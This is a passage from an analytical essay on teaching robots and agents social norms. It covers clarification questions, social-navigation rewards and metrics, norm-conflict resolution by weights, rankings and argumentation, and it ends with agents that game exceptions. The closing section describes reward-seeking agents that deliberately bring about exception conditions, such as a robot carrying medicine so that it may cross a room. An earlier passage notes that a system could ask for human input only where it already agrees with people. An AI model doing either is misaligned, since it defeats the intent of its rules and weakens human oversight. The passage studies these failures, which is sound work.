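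Retrieval also worked better in EgoNormia than in NormAct. Giving GPT-4o the five most similar examples from the rest of the collection raised its score to 49.2%, while random examples raised it only to 41.3%. The retrieved examples were solved cases that show how a norm applies, whereas NormAct's database contained general statements. For a care home, a file of past incidents with the right response to each may therefore be more useful than a longer handbook.

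### When to ask and when to wait

If the robot cannot tell whether a norm applies, it can ask. Suppose a group of residents is sitting in silence in the lounge, perhaps for a memorial and perhaps because nobody has anything to say. Crossing the room during a memorial would count as a loss of 5 points, and going round loses 2. Let $p$ be the probability that it is a memorial and $a$ the burden that a question places on whoever answers it. The expected losses are

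$$\text{cross: } 5p, \qquad \text{go round: } 2, \qquad \text{ask: } a + 2p,$$

because after asking, the robot goes round only if the answer is yes. At $p = 0.4$, asking is best if $a$ is below 1.2. At $p = 0.1$ it has to be below 0.3, and at $p = 0.9$ below 0.2. So the robot should ask when it is really unsure and the alternatives differ enough to matter, and otherwise act on its best guess.

The value of $a$ depends on whom the robot asks. Asking the silent group would be as bad as crossing the room, while a carer in the corridor might not mind. Answering 40 questions a day at 15 seconds each takes staff ten minutes. The task reward does not include this time, so a robot trained on deliveries alone will ask too often if questions save it time and never if they don't. An answer the robot can reuse, such as where the mop goes, is worth more than in the sum above.

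Models do not reliably learn to ask for clarification on their own. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compared ways of training tool-using agents on examples of what not to do. None of the trained versions learned to ask which contact was meant when an instruction could refer to more than one. The paper cites earlier work in which agents learned to ask after training on examples of clarifying conversations, which suggests designers have to teach this skill directly.

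A norm against bothering people can also stop an agent from asking when it should. In one NormAct task, the planner is lost and has to ask for directions. Some people nearby are talking, and someone else is free. When the researchers told the planners not to interrupt conversations, compliance rose from 68.7% to 92.7%, but the share of trials in which they both complied and asked someone fell from 56.0% to 42.7%. With that instruction, they interrupted nobody but failed to complete the task in half of all trials. NormAct counts a question to the free person as a full success and does not measure the burden on that person.

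Designers can decide in advance what an agent should ask about. Krakovna and colleagues describe a proposal by Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh in which designers list which features of a place the agent may change freely, and the agent asks a supervisor about changing others. The care-home robot could open doors without asking but would need permission to move a resident's belongings.

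Waiting is better than asking when the robot would have to wake someone to ask, or when the answer is likely to become clear anyway, for example because a carer is about to cross the lounge. But while the robot waits, its dinner trays get cold and it still takes up space, so it should first move out of the doorway.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system could learn to seek human input when its judgement already agrees with people's, and act without asking when it disagrees. The number of questions a robot asks therefore does not show whether it understands the home or is careful.

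## Moving among pedestrians and drivers

The care-home robot can seldom ask how it should pass someone in a corridor, because the encounter is over in a few seconds, so it needs norms it can apply while moving. Researchers have also gone furthest in quantifying norms for movement, in a field known as social navigation.

### Measuring manners

Many of the measures go back to the anthropologist Edward Hall, who divided the space around a person into intimate, personal, social and public zones. *RESONATE* (2026), a testbed for service robots, records the share of time a robot spends in each zone and how close it comes to the nearest person. It also adds up the robot's changes of heading, since people find a smooth path easier to predict. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) includes the time to collision, which is how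 long the robot and a person would take to collide if neither changed course, and a low value means that one of them should already have given way. Researchers also count how often the robot passes people on the expected side, and check whether it drives between people facing each other in a group.

### Two routes past a conversation

Ahmadi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *Think When It Matters*, use a policy trained with a typical navigation reward, which comes from an earlier system called Falcon. The robot earns reward for progress towards its goal and loses some for every step, for collisions and for coming within 2 metres of a person. In simplified form,

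$$r_t = (D_{t-1} - D_t) - 1 - \kappa\, c_t - w \sum_{i:\, d_i < 2} e^{-d_i} ,$$

where $D_t$ is the distance to the goal in metres, $c_t$ is 1 if the robot hits something and 0 otherwise, and $d_i$ is the distance to person $i$. The penalty weights are $\kappa$ for collisions and $w$ for closeness.

Suppose two residents stand talking 2 metres apart, and the robot's goal is 6 metres away, beyond them. The robot moves 1 metre per step. The straight route takes six steps and runs midway between the residents. A route that passes 1 metre behind one of them takes ten steps. Progress adds up to 6 on both routes, and neither involves a collision.

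On the straight route, the robot spends three steps within 2 metres of both residents, at distances of 1.41, 1 and 1.41 metres. The sum in the last term is therefore $2 \times (0.243 + 0.368 + 0.243) \approx 1.71$. On the detour the robot is equally close to only one of them, so the sum is 0.85. With $w$ at 5, the totals are

$$\text{between: } 6 - 6 - 5 \times 1.71 \approx -8.5, \qquad \text{round: } 6 - 10 - 5 \times 0.85 \approx -8.3 .$$

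The robot goes round, but only just, because the two routes break even when $w$ is about 4.7.

If a third resident is reading 2 metres behind the first, with her back to the others, and there is a wall on the far side of the pair, the detour passes 1 metre from two people. The sum is then 1.71 on both routes and the straight one is still four steps shorter, so the robot drives through the conversation whatever the value of $w$. The reward measures only closeness, so the penalty for passing between two people is the same whether they are talking or ignoring each other. A separate penalty of more than 4 for passing between people who face each other would solve the problem, if the robot can tell which way they are facing.

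The reward needs another term for people who are walking. Falcon's reward predicts each person's position over the next few steps and penalises the robot if it would come within 5 centimetres of that position at the same moment. A conflict on the next step counts for 1/2 of the full weight, one on the step after that for 1/3, and so on.

### From passing sides to camera images

*Socially Aware Motion Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) described one of the first systems to put a social norm into such a reward. According to *Analysis of Social Robotic Navigation approaches* (2020), its designers thought people's passing habits come from efficient mutual avoidance rather than a fixed set of rules. They therefore trained several agents together, each anticipating the others, and added a small penalty for passing on the unwanted side.

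They compared a version without this penalty with left-handed and right-handed versions. Without the penalty, the agents developed habits that matched neither convention, passing oncoming agents on the right but also overtaking on the right. The penalty kept agents to the chosen side, but they did about 20% worse on the paper's measure of travel time because following the norm often requires a longer path. The designers also tested the method on a robot that drove among pedestrians at walking speed.

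Which side to pass on is an easy norm to encode, because designers can switch sides by reversing the penalty. Designers of recent systems have attempted norms that depend on what a place is for or how people feel. This is possible mainly because these systems start with much more knowledge, either from large pretrained models or from experiments on human comfort.

### Learning where people may walk

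In *SocialNav*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to keep to pavements and crossings and stay off lawns. A vision-language model with 3 billion parameters interprets the camera images, and a second network turns that interpretation into the robot's next five positions. The 7 million training samples include routes reconstructed from internet videos and 1.2 million images on which annotators outlined where pedestrians may walk, both by law and by custom.

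The system first learns by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Its main reward compares the robot's average distance from forbidden ground, $\bar d$, with that of an expert route:

$$R_{\text{social}} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-(\bar d - \bar d_{\text{expert}})/0.5}} .$$

A robot that keeps as far from the lawn as the expert scores 1, and one that keeps half a metre further away scores 1.46. Smaller terms reward smooth movement, progress and similarity to the expert. The social reward does not depend on people, so "social" here means respecting the layout of a place.

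Guo and colleagues tested the system on 180 trips in nine simulated scenes. CityWalker was the strongest of the earlier systems they compared it with. They measured compliance as the share of the robot's distance that was on permitted ground, and counted every failed trip as zero. The last column shows compliance on successful trips alone, which is the overall compliance divided by the success rate. All figures are percentages.

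| System | Trips completed | Compliance, failures as zero | Compliance on completed trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityWalker | 47.8 | 36.1 | 76 |
| SocialNav, trained only on real robots' routes | 65.0 | 58.0 | 89 |
| SocialNav, all data, imitation only | 84.4 | 78.2 | 93 |
| The same with reinforcement learning but no social reward | 84.7 | 61.4 | 72 |
| Full SocialNav | 86.1 | 82.5 | 96 |

Guo and colleagues emphasise that compliance was more than double CityWalker's. Most of that difference is because CityWalker failed more often. On completed trips, compliance was 96%, compared with 76% for CityWalker. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* avoids this problem by computing its social measures only on successful trips.

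The most informative result is in the fourth row, where reinforcement learning without the social reward undid much of the compliance the robot had learned by imitation but hardly changed its success rate. The robot had found shortcuts, like the care-home robot's path in front of the television.

In real trials at a street crossing, in an office park and in a shopping mall, a robot dog running SocialNav reached its goal on 51 of 60 trips, compared with 37 for CityWalker. The trials measured whether the robot arrived, not whether it complied with social norms, and a trip could count as successful even if the robot had collided twice.

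### Building in a model of comfort

Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *RLSLM*, took their social term from psychological experiments on how people move around one another. The discomfort that a robot causes a person at distance $d$ is

$$F = \frac{I_{\text{robot}} \times I_{\text{person}}}{d^2},$$

up to a maximum. The value of $I_{\text{person}}$ depends on which way the person is facing. With the published parameters it is about 1.48 for someone who faces the robot and 1.04 for someone with their back to it, so the robot causes 42% more discomfort in front of a person than behind them at the same distance. In the example with the third resident, this makes the gap between the talkers worse than the gap behind them. With a large enough weight on discomfort, the robot would go round.

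Kou and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning agent to balance this discomfort against the energy it uses. Thirty people then each took the place of a bystander in virtual reality while the agent walked past, and rated their comfort from 1 to 5. The agent scored 4.21 on average, 1.12 points above the better of two rule-based methods. When the researchers removed the part of the model that depends on which way people face, the agent walked in front of the person in 23 of 42 test scenes, compared with 5 for the full model. When they quadrupled the normal weight on discomfort, the agent took excessively cautious detours.

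The two competing methods date from 2009 and 2011, and neither uses learning. The ratings therefore do not show whether the agent did well because it learned or because it had a better model of comfort. The bystanders also never moved, so the agent did not have to predict anyone's path or decide who should go first.

### Calling on a larger model near people

Vision-language models can interpret a scene better than a small policy, but they are slow. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore use Falcon's policy to control the robot most of the time. When the robot has recently spent too many steps close to people, a vision-language model with 2 billion parameters takes over and plans the next eight actions. A trigger distance of 0.8 metres worked best.

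On one simulated benchmark, the combined system reached its goal on 62.1% of trips and hit a person on 34.5%, compared with 56.3% and 41.2% for Falcon alone. On a second benchmark, success rose from 51.7% to 70.4%, and collisions fell from 40.7% to 20.8%. Ahmadi and colleagues took the figures for Falcon from earlier papers rather than rerunning it.

In these tests, the simulation paused for about 2.4 seconds each time the model ran. With more realistic timing on the first benchmark, success fell to 56.9% and collisions rose to 40.2%, about the same as Falcon alone. A person walking at normal speed covers roughly 3 metres in 2.4 seconds, so a model that starts processing when someone is 0.8 metres away will usually respond too late. The system's success and collision rates on this benchmark are all multiples of 1/174, which suggests 174 trips. That is too few to distinguish 62% from 57% reliably,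 so both the gain and its disappearance could be due to chance. Ahmadi and colleagues also ran the system on a real humanoid robot, using an external motion-capture system to locate people.

### Negotiating who goes first

When a person and a vehicle approach the same spot, each has to guess what the other will do. HAVA's simulated junction had a fixed rule for who goes first, but often there is no such rule. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* studied this situation with a computer game. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle. Their paths cross, and the players can change only their speed. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some while speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross gains 50. In a collision, the pedestrian ends up with −150 points and the vehicle with −100.

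Ninety-six people played 3,456 rounds against one another. By comparing smooth rounds with bad ones, the researchers derived three principles:

- Outcome predictability means that it becomes clear early on who will go first. A network trained on the human rounds estimates the probability $p_i$ of each outcome (pedestrian first, vehicle first or collision), and the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ measures the uncertainty. It is 1.58 if all three are equally likely and 0.57 if one has a probability of 90% and the others 5% each.
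- Value alignment means that one player insists and the other yields. The researchers express each player's attitude as an angle between 0° (selfish) and 90° (altruistic). The two angles should add up to about 90°.
- Advantage awareness means that the player who is closer or faster goes first.

In the first test, five language models each controlled one player for two seconds at 6,924 moments from the recorded rounds, while the other player repeated what the person had originally done. Given only a description of the game, three of the models created a higher risk of collision than people did but didn't get across first any more often. With the three principles in their prompts, the same models created less risk than people and still went first about as often.

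Language models are too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to copy the decisions of one, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Another 24 people each played 72 rounds against these networks. With the principles, the network and its human partner together earned nearly four times as many points as with the plain description, and 43% more than pairs of people had. The human partners also did best against this network, averaging 68 points.

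A much simpler instruction worked almost as well. The network trained to imitate a model that was told to prioritize avoiding collisions over going first scored within about 11% of the best total and beat the human pairs by about 28%. A collision leaves the two players with a combined −250 points, so caution alone earns a high score in this game. The principles still helped, because the cautious model gave up going first more often than people do.

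The study trained two agents with rewards, one with the principles and one without. With the principles, the estimated collision probability settled at about 0.05 and the two players' angles added up to about 90°. Without them, the figures were about 0.15 and 75°. However, the agent with the principles also had twice the penalty weight on collision risk, so the principles may not explain the whole difference. Neither of these agents played against a person.

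Networks trained to copy human players scored lower than the network with the principles, and the one trained only on the smoothest rounds did worst of these. The researchers think this was because its training data included no examples of players recovering from a bad start.

One of the principles would be questionable on a real street. The prompt encouraged the vehicle to be somewhat bolder because it loses fewer points in a collision, and in the human rounds the vehicle usually went first even from equal starting positions. A driverless car that followed this norm would press ahead because the pedestrian has more to lose.

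### What the measures miss

A robot can score well on keeping its distance from people and still hit them often. In Ahmadi and colleagues' comparison, the standard route planner A* stayed more than 1 metre from everyone on 90.4% of steps, yet it hit somebody on 54.8% of trips. Their own system scored 92.3% on the same measure. Most steps take place far from anyone, so they raise the score without testing how the robot behaves near people.

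Distance is also only loosely related to how people feel. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, had 32 volunteers walk towards a robot in a corridor and rate their comfort from 1 to 5. The volunteers did not know that an operator was steering the robot. Over 158 usable trials, the correlation between closest distance and comfort was 0.22, where 0 means no relationship. Speed mattered about as much. Average comfort fell from 4.04 at 1.4 metres per second to 3.56 at twice that speed. Of the six measures, time to collision had the strongest relationship with comfort.

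The volunteers' comfort rose sharply as the robot's closest distance increased to about half a metre, then levelled off. A reward that still penalises a robot at 1.9 metres may therefore cause unnecessary detours. But the volunteers were 26 years old on average, and most were familiar with robots, so residents of a care home might prefer more space. *Walking with Robots* (2026) points out that the right distance depends on the situation, the culture and the person.

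*Metrics vs Surveys* (Trepella, Martini and colleagues, 2025) compares eleven common measures with the opinions of 70 people, who watched overhead animations of 24 real robot runs and rated qualities such as friendliness and how early the robot adjusted its path. Trepella and colleagues conclude that the measures capture some of what people notice but miss important parts. The raters did not meet the robot themselves, so even their ratings are an indirect guide to how meeting it feels.

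Of the recent systems described here, only RLSLM was evaluated by asking people to rate their comfort. The evaluations of SocialNav and of Ahmadi and colleagues' system used computed measures, and the crossing study relied mainly on points. *Walking with Robots* notes that most research on social navigation takes place in simulations and laboratories. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) reviewed over 100 systems based on deep reinforcement learning and found no standard social measures and an imbalance between technical and human-centred evaluation.

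A robot can also learn the wrong behavior from simulated pedestrians. Those in SocialNav's tests follow their own routes and do not cooperate with the robot. Real people usually step aside a little, and a robot that doesn't account for this may stop because it predicts that every route through a crowd is blocked. A stationary robot does well on most social measures, even though it may be blocking the corridor. Measures computed only on successful trips exclude these failures.

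The crossing study comes closest to showing this effect. When told to prioritise avoiding collisions, the language model Llama-4-Maverick slowed down in 56.5% of its decisions, while people slowed down in a third of the same situations. Designers can detect such behaviour by also recording how long the robot stands still and how often people have to walk round it.

### On streets and pavements

Commercial robots and driverless cars provide evidence from people who did not volunteer for an experiment. These systems combine many components, so reward training is not necessarily the cause of their mistakes.

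Robots can be a nuisance without obviously breaking a rule. ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026) reports that a runner filmed a cluster of Coco delivery robots blocking a pavement. The company apologised and said an error had made several robots change route at once as they left their station. Each robot might have passed every test described above, because those tests mostly involve one robot at a time.

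Other cases involve clear traffic rules, such as the US requirement that drivers stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) describes a query that the US road safety regulator opened on 6 November 2026 into 2,895 of Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo had finished updating its software on 17 November 2025 to stop its cars from passing such buses, but the regulator says most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, and the regulator has not yet decided whether the fix was adequate. The rule is explicit and Waymo knew about the problem, so the difficulty must lie in recognising the situation or acting on it.

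Maxwell (2026) reports in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* that a Waymo car tried to get round highway patrol cars on a San Francisco motorway. This is a single incident, but it shows that a car sometimes has to understand why the vehicles ahead are going slowly.

Parking produces far more violations. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) cites city figures showing that Waymo's cars received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and 17 July 2026. The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 each. The cars received about 11 a day in 2025 and 21 a day in 2026, although the increase may only reflect more cars or more trips. For the company, a fine of this size works like the fixed penalty for cutting through the lunch queue.

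## Conflicts between norms and between the people who hold them

A driverless taxi has to let its passengers out somewhere, even on a street where stopping is illegal. The right response to a conflict depends on whether it is between two norms, between a norm and the task, or between people who disagree about which norm applies.

Plato's dilemma is a clash between two norms. Someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but their child needs to go to hospital. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, define a conflict as two obligations that nobody can fulfil together:

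$$\text{Conflict}(\phi,\psi) \leftrightarrow \mathbf{O}\phi \wedge \mathbf{O}\psi \wedge \neg\Diamond(\phi \wedge \psi),$$

where $\Diamond$ here means "it is possible that". Most people would go to the hospital. But in standard deontic logic, two contradictory obligations make everything obligatory, including setting fire to the restaurant. An agent therefore needs a way to stop the contradiction from spreading, as well as a way to choose.

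A norm can also make the task impossible. Alcaraz gives the example of a self-driving car that must not cross a solid line but finds an obstacle in its lane. An agent that always puts norms before its task will wait behind the obstacle, possibly for ever. Designers who want the car to drive round it can write an exception for obstacles. They can also make the task a duty with its own weight or rank, which turns the problem into a conflict between two norms.

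Finally, people may disagree about which norm applies, even if each party's own norms are consistent. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, imagine a smart home that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. The parents want to handle it themselves, the local law calls for alerting the police, and the manufacturer does not want to report its customers unless it has to.

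### Adding up violations

Kasenberg and Scheutz deal with clashes between norms by giving each norm a weight and minimising the total weight of the violations. Their test case is a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that shares two rooms with a person. The robot does not learn from reward. It plans with known probabilities and has four norms, written in temporal logic:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
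| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Do not get damaged | 200 |
| Do not injure people or let them come to harm | 40,000 |

At every step, the robot can suspend any norm at a cost equal to its weight. The automaton that tracks a suspended norm stays in its current state, as if the step had not happened. If $x_{i,t}$ is 1 when the robot suspends norm $i$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, the robot looks for the policy with the lowest expected value of

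$$\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i\, x_{i,t},$$

with $\gamma$ at 0.99.

In one scenario, vacuuming up a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle will evaporate in three steps. The penalty is $1 + 0.99 + 0.98 = 2.97$ for leaving it and 200 for vacuuming it, so the robot waits. In another, there is broken glass on the floor, and at each step the person has a one-in-eight chance of walking in and getting hurt. The penalty for ignoring the glass for one step is $1 + 0.125 \times 40{,}000 = 5{,}001$, so the robot vacuums it up despite the damage to itself.

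In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person about the glass, but the person is on the phone. The robot needs one step to reach them, and the call has an 80% chance of still going on by then. Interrupting it has an expected cost of $5 \times 0.99 \times 0.8 = 3.96$. Leaving the glass on the floor forever adds $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The total is less than 200, so the robot interrupts the call and leaves the glass where it is.

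This last choice depends on the discount factor as well as the weights. With $\gamma$ at 0.996, the total penalty for leaving the glass for ever would be 250, and the robot would vacuum it up instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether future wrongs should count for less, but without discounting, the penalty for breaking any norm for ever is infinite. The method also needs the weights in advance, and its computation grows exponentially with the number of norms.

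### One serious violation against many trivial ones

A priority ordering ranks the norms and never allows a higher one to be broken to satisfy a lower one. Suppose a robot is bringing a trolley of lunches down a care-home corridor where a resident has fallen asleep in his wheelchair. Squeezing past will wake him, which has a weight of 20. Waiting for a carer to move him will make every lunch late, which has a weight of 1 per lunch. The ranking puts his sleep first, so the robot waits regardless of how many lunches will be late.

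| Situation | Adding up weights | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 15 lunches | Waits (15 against 20) | Waits |
| 30 lunches | Wakes him (30 against 20) | Waits |
| 1 lunch, and only a 2% chance of waking him | Squeezes past (1 against 0.4) | Waits |

Most people would probably prefer the weights here, but the ranking looks better when the serious violation is an injury. With Kasenberg and Scheutz's weights, enough uncleaned rooms would justify hurting someone. Their robot would also leave the glass on the floor, even if it couldn't warn anyone, when the chance of the person walking in was below about one in 40,000 per step, because the risk would then add less than 100 to the 100 for the mess. A robot that ranked injuries first would vacuum up the glass however small the chance.

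Designers can combine the two methods. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, give every norm both a level and a weight. Norms on a higher level always take priority over those below, and weights add up within a level. For example, if one obligation matters as much as three lesser ones combined, it gets a weight of $3k$ and they get $k$ each. The care home could put injuries on the upper level, and sleep and late lunches on the lower one. Somebody still has to decide which norms can outweigh one another, and the upper level would still have the problem of the car that never leaves its garage.

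### Which arguments survive

Weights and rankings help little when people disagree about whether a norm applies. Phan Minh Dung's 1995 version of formal argumentation represents such a dispute as a graph. Each argument is a point, and an arrow from one argument to another means that the first attacks the second. The method determines which arguments can be accepted from the attacks alone, without considering the arguments' content.

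Suppose the home has a norm against entering bedrooms at night. Staff argue that the robot should check on a resident because she has fallen twice this month, which attacks the norm. She replies that a sensor mat by her bed already reports falls, which attacks the staff's argument. The procedure accepts every argument that has no remaining attackers, rejects everything that the accepted arguments attack, and repeats until nothing changes. The set of accepted arguments is called the grounded extension. Nothing attacks the resident's argument, so the procedure accepts it and rejects the staff's argument. That was the only attack on the norm, so the procedure accepts the norm too. If the mat is broken tonight, that fact defeats her argument, so the procedure accepts the staff's argument and rejects the norm.

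Suppose instead she says that she has asked not to be disturbed, and the staff think her falls outweigh her wishes. The two arguments attack each other, so every argument in the graph has an attacker and the procedure accepts none of them. Another approach looks for preferred extensions, which are sets of arguments that do not attack one another, counter every attack from outside and cannot be made any larger. There are two here, one with her wish and the norm and the other with only the staff's argument. Each is a coherent position, and the graph gives no reason to choose between them.

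### Jiminy

Liao and colleagues use this method in an architecture named after Jiminy Cricket, Pinocchio's conscience. Each stakeholder has a software representative, called an avatar, that turns their norms into arguments.

In the smart home, the child argues that medical use of marijuana is not illegal, but an observation that the use is recreational defeats this argument. That leaves the law's argument for calling the police and the parents' and the manufacturer's arguments against calling them. The two sides attack each other, which again produces two preferred extensions.

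To choose between them, the system compares the values behind each side. In the example, the values rank from highest to lowest as legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to consumers and health. The case for calling the police rests on legality and health, and the case against rests on everything except legality. Liao and colleagues consider two ways to compare such sets:

- Under the "democratic" principle, a set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it contains one that ranks at least as high. Legality outranks everything, so the home calls the police.
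- Under the "elitist" principle, a set is at least as good as another if the other set contains some value that none of its own values ranks below. Both sets contain health, the lowest value, so the result is a tie.

Swapping just the top two values in the ranking would reverse the democratic verdict. The arguments show what the parties disagree about, but the ranking determines the outcome, and it is simply assumed in the example.

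Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023) rely less on a ranking in *The Jiminy Advisor*. If the arguments alone do not resolve a dilemma, their version first combines the stakeholders' norms, since the stakeholders' joint expertise may resolve it. If this fails, it applies rules about whose view prevails in which context.

### Training an agent on the verdict

Alcaraz objects that Jiminy has to reason in real time before the agent acts, and cannot learn from what happens afterwards. His own architecture, π-NoCCHIO, holds the debate during training. The avatars do not choose actions. They judge the situation that an action led to, one norm at a time:

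1. The software turns the state into facts, such as "on the road" or "parking within 40 metres".
2. Each avatar turns these facts into arguments about the norm.
3. The system merges everyone's arguments and attacks into one graph and computes the grounded extension.
4. If the norm is neither accepted nor rejected, a ranking of the stakeholders decides which side of a mutual attack wins. If that does not settle the matter, the norm counts as not in force.
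5. If the norm is in force and the agent has not complied with it, the agent receives a violation signal of −1.

In Alcaraz's example, a taxi has stopped on a city road next to an almost empty car park. The taxi company argues that taxis may stop on the road, and law enforcement replies that there is parking nearby. No argument counters this reply, so the prohibition on stopping holds and the taxi receives a reward of −1.

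When no ranking settles a dispute, the default in step 4 always favours whoever wants to set the norm aside. In the dispute about night checks, ranking residents above staff makes entering the bedroom a violation, and the opposite ranking makes it acceptable. Without a ranking, the norm stays undecided, so the robot is allowed to go in.

The agent chooses by priority ordering, either strictly or with a tolerance margin $\delta$ that works like the $\tau$ described earlier. Suppose three actions have these values:

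| Action | Violation value | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 10 |
| b | −1 | 20 |
| c | −0.2 | 15 |

Under strict ordering, the agent picks a. With $\delta$ at 0.3, c is also acceptable, and the agent picks c instead because it has a higher task value. The margin also keeps the agent from discarding a good action because of a tiny error in its learned values.

Alcaraz also suggests setting the margin as a percentage of the gap between the best and worst actions. With this rule, adding a terrible action that the agent never takes can widen the margin enough to make a bad action acceptable. At 10%, the margin in the example is 0.1, and the agent picks a. If a fourth action with a violation value of −10 became available, the margin would grow to 1 and the agent would pick b.

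### The taxi experiments

Alcaraz tested π-NoCCHIO with Q-learning agents that trained for two million steps on a grid of 100 squares, where a taxi earns 100 points for picking up a passenger and taking them to a building. The taxi loses 1 point per step, or 0.5 if it drives fast. Three norms forbid driving on the pavement, speeding, and stopping on the road, and the taxi company and law enforcement each have an avatar. One passenger waits at the roadside. Picking up the other, who counts as waiting at a parking space, loses the taxi 5 points.

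| Version | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | 77 points out of a possible 79, no violations |
| B | A bonus for the pick-up and no time penalty before it | 140.5 points, the maximum, with no violations |
| C | The speed limit sometimes applies despite an exception | The agent adapts and complies |
| D | A short cut leads across one pavement square | The strict agent stays off it; the agent with a margin of 1 takes it |

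In version A, the agent lost two points because it could not detect when morning was about to end. In version B, it reached the maximum score partly by waiting until evening, when an exception allowed it to speed. Version C simulates a human operator who overrides the avatars. The agent's input includes whether an operator has switched a norm on or off, so the agent can respond without retraining.

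These experiments show that an agent can learn from the avatars' verdicts, at least in a small world with correct labels. They hardly test disagreement, because every attack in the three graphs runs in only one direction. The grounded extension therefore settled every case, and the ranking of stakeholders was never used. For example, law enforcement's rule that there are no exceptions in cities can attack the company's argument that a late taxi may speed, but the company has no reply, so the design of the graph had already decided the outcome.

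### Learning the exceptions from data

Someone has to write each avatar's arguments. A manufacturer may have the resources to do this, but Alcaraz points out that ordinary users may lack the time and expertise. He proposes ARIA, an algorithm that builds the graph from records of past decisions. It looks for exceptions to a norm that designers have to supply.

ARIA starts with one argument representing the decision. It then adds attacks one at a time, each from a fact in the data, and searches for the graph that makes the fewest wrong predictions. If two graphs are equally accurate, it chooses the one with fewer attacks. To predict a new case, it keeps only the facts that are true in that case and checks whether the decision survives the remaining attacks.

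Alcaraz compared ARIA with a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, on six public datasets. Three are medical, and the others cover congressional votes, irises and wines. ARIA was right in 91.5% of cases on average, compared with 89.5% for the standard classifier. Its lead comes entirely from the heart disease data, where ARIA scored 79.3% and the standard classifier 57.8%. On the other five datasets, ARIA averaged 93.9% and the standard classifier 95.9%. This suggests that a graph people can read need not be much less accurate than a standard classifier. The results provide little evidence about how well ARIA handles exceptions to norms, because tasks such as identifying iris species don't involve norms.

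Only one dataset concerns moral choices. It contains 200 cases from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. Two versions of ARIA each scored 98.4%, but Alcaraz reports no score from a standard classifier for comparison. If he held back 30% of the cases for testing, as he did with the other datasets, each version made about one error in 60 test cases.

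In one scenario, both graphs justify sparing two people crossing legally instead of five crossing illegally. In one of the graphs, nothing can override the legal crossing. Such a rule may predict people's answers well even if they would not endorse it. Alcaraz also evaluated ARIA and π-NoCCHIO separately, so these tests do not show how an agent would behave when trained on exceptions ARIA had learned.

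### Who sets the ranking

Liao and colleagues expect certification authorities to supply the values and their order when they approve a system for sale, though users could choose the order for systems that are not safety-critical. They leave open how to decide on the order. They suggest that another layer of argumentation may be needed, but that layer could also end in a tie. They also worry about fairness, because a stakeholder who writes their norms after seeing everyone else's can tailor them to win.

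The choice of stakeholders matters as much as the ranking. In the smart home, the parents and the child count as one stakeholder, "the family", although they disagree and the parents contribute three norms while the child contributes a single argument. In the taxi experiments, neither passengers nor pedestrians have an avatar. ARIA could represent such people, but not on equal terms, because the company would write its own arguments while users would be represented by a model based on past behaviour.

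The best case for computed verdicts is that people can inspect and contest them. Jiminy can report which argument prevailed and what defeated the others, whereas a weight of 20 for waking a resident comes without a reason. But Liao and colleagues count stakeholders as agreeing when a set of arguments survives, even though the people whose arguments lost may not have changed their minds. The verdict gives the robot a needed decision about what to do, but it doesn't resolve the stakeholders' disagreement.

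π-NoCCHIO can also hide the disagreement. The agent receives the same −1 whether everyone supports a norm or half the residents reject it. Alcaraz suggests removing the avatars after training to keep the stakeholders' information private, and reconnecting them if the agent causes harm. This protects the company's secrets, but a resident who wants to know why the robot comes into her room at night would have to wait for an accident to find out. The home could at least publish a list of the verdicts that only the ranking decided, because in those cases one side lost although nobody had answered its argument.

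## Exceptions, and agents that bring them about for gain

Alcaraz uses a version of Pac-Man to show how an exception can backfire. The game bans eating ghosts, except that Pac-Man may eat an orange ghost next to it to protect itself. Eating a ghost earns 200 points and each step loses 1. Leaving aside discounting and danger, an agent trained by reward therefore gains by walking up to 199 steps to get next to an orange ghost. It commits no violation, because the exception applies by the time it eats. The exception is also badly written, since Pac-Man nearly always has to be next to a ghost to eat it.

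A more sensible exception can fail in the same way. For example, a tram might have to keep to the speed limit unless it is behind schedule. If it earns reward for carrying passengers and arriving on time, it can make itself late by waiting at a stop for more people to board, then speed to make up the time.

Norms need exceptions because no simple rule fits every situation. A self-driving car should stay off the pavement unless a fire engine behind it needs to pass. Defeasible rules can express such exceptions, but a reward-seeking agent treats the condition that triggers an exception as one more state it can try to reach. The care-home robot may cross in front of the television when it carries emergency medicine. Suppose it can pick up a packet of medicine on its way by taking one extra step. The trip through the common room is then worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 5.88 \approx 4.29$, compared with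 3.12 for the side corridor, so the robot takes medicine along with every lunch. Raising the penalty for crossing doesn't help, because the robot never incurs it.

### Avoidance, violation and reward hacking

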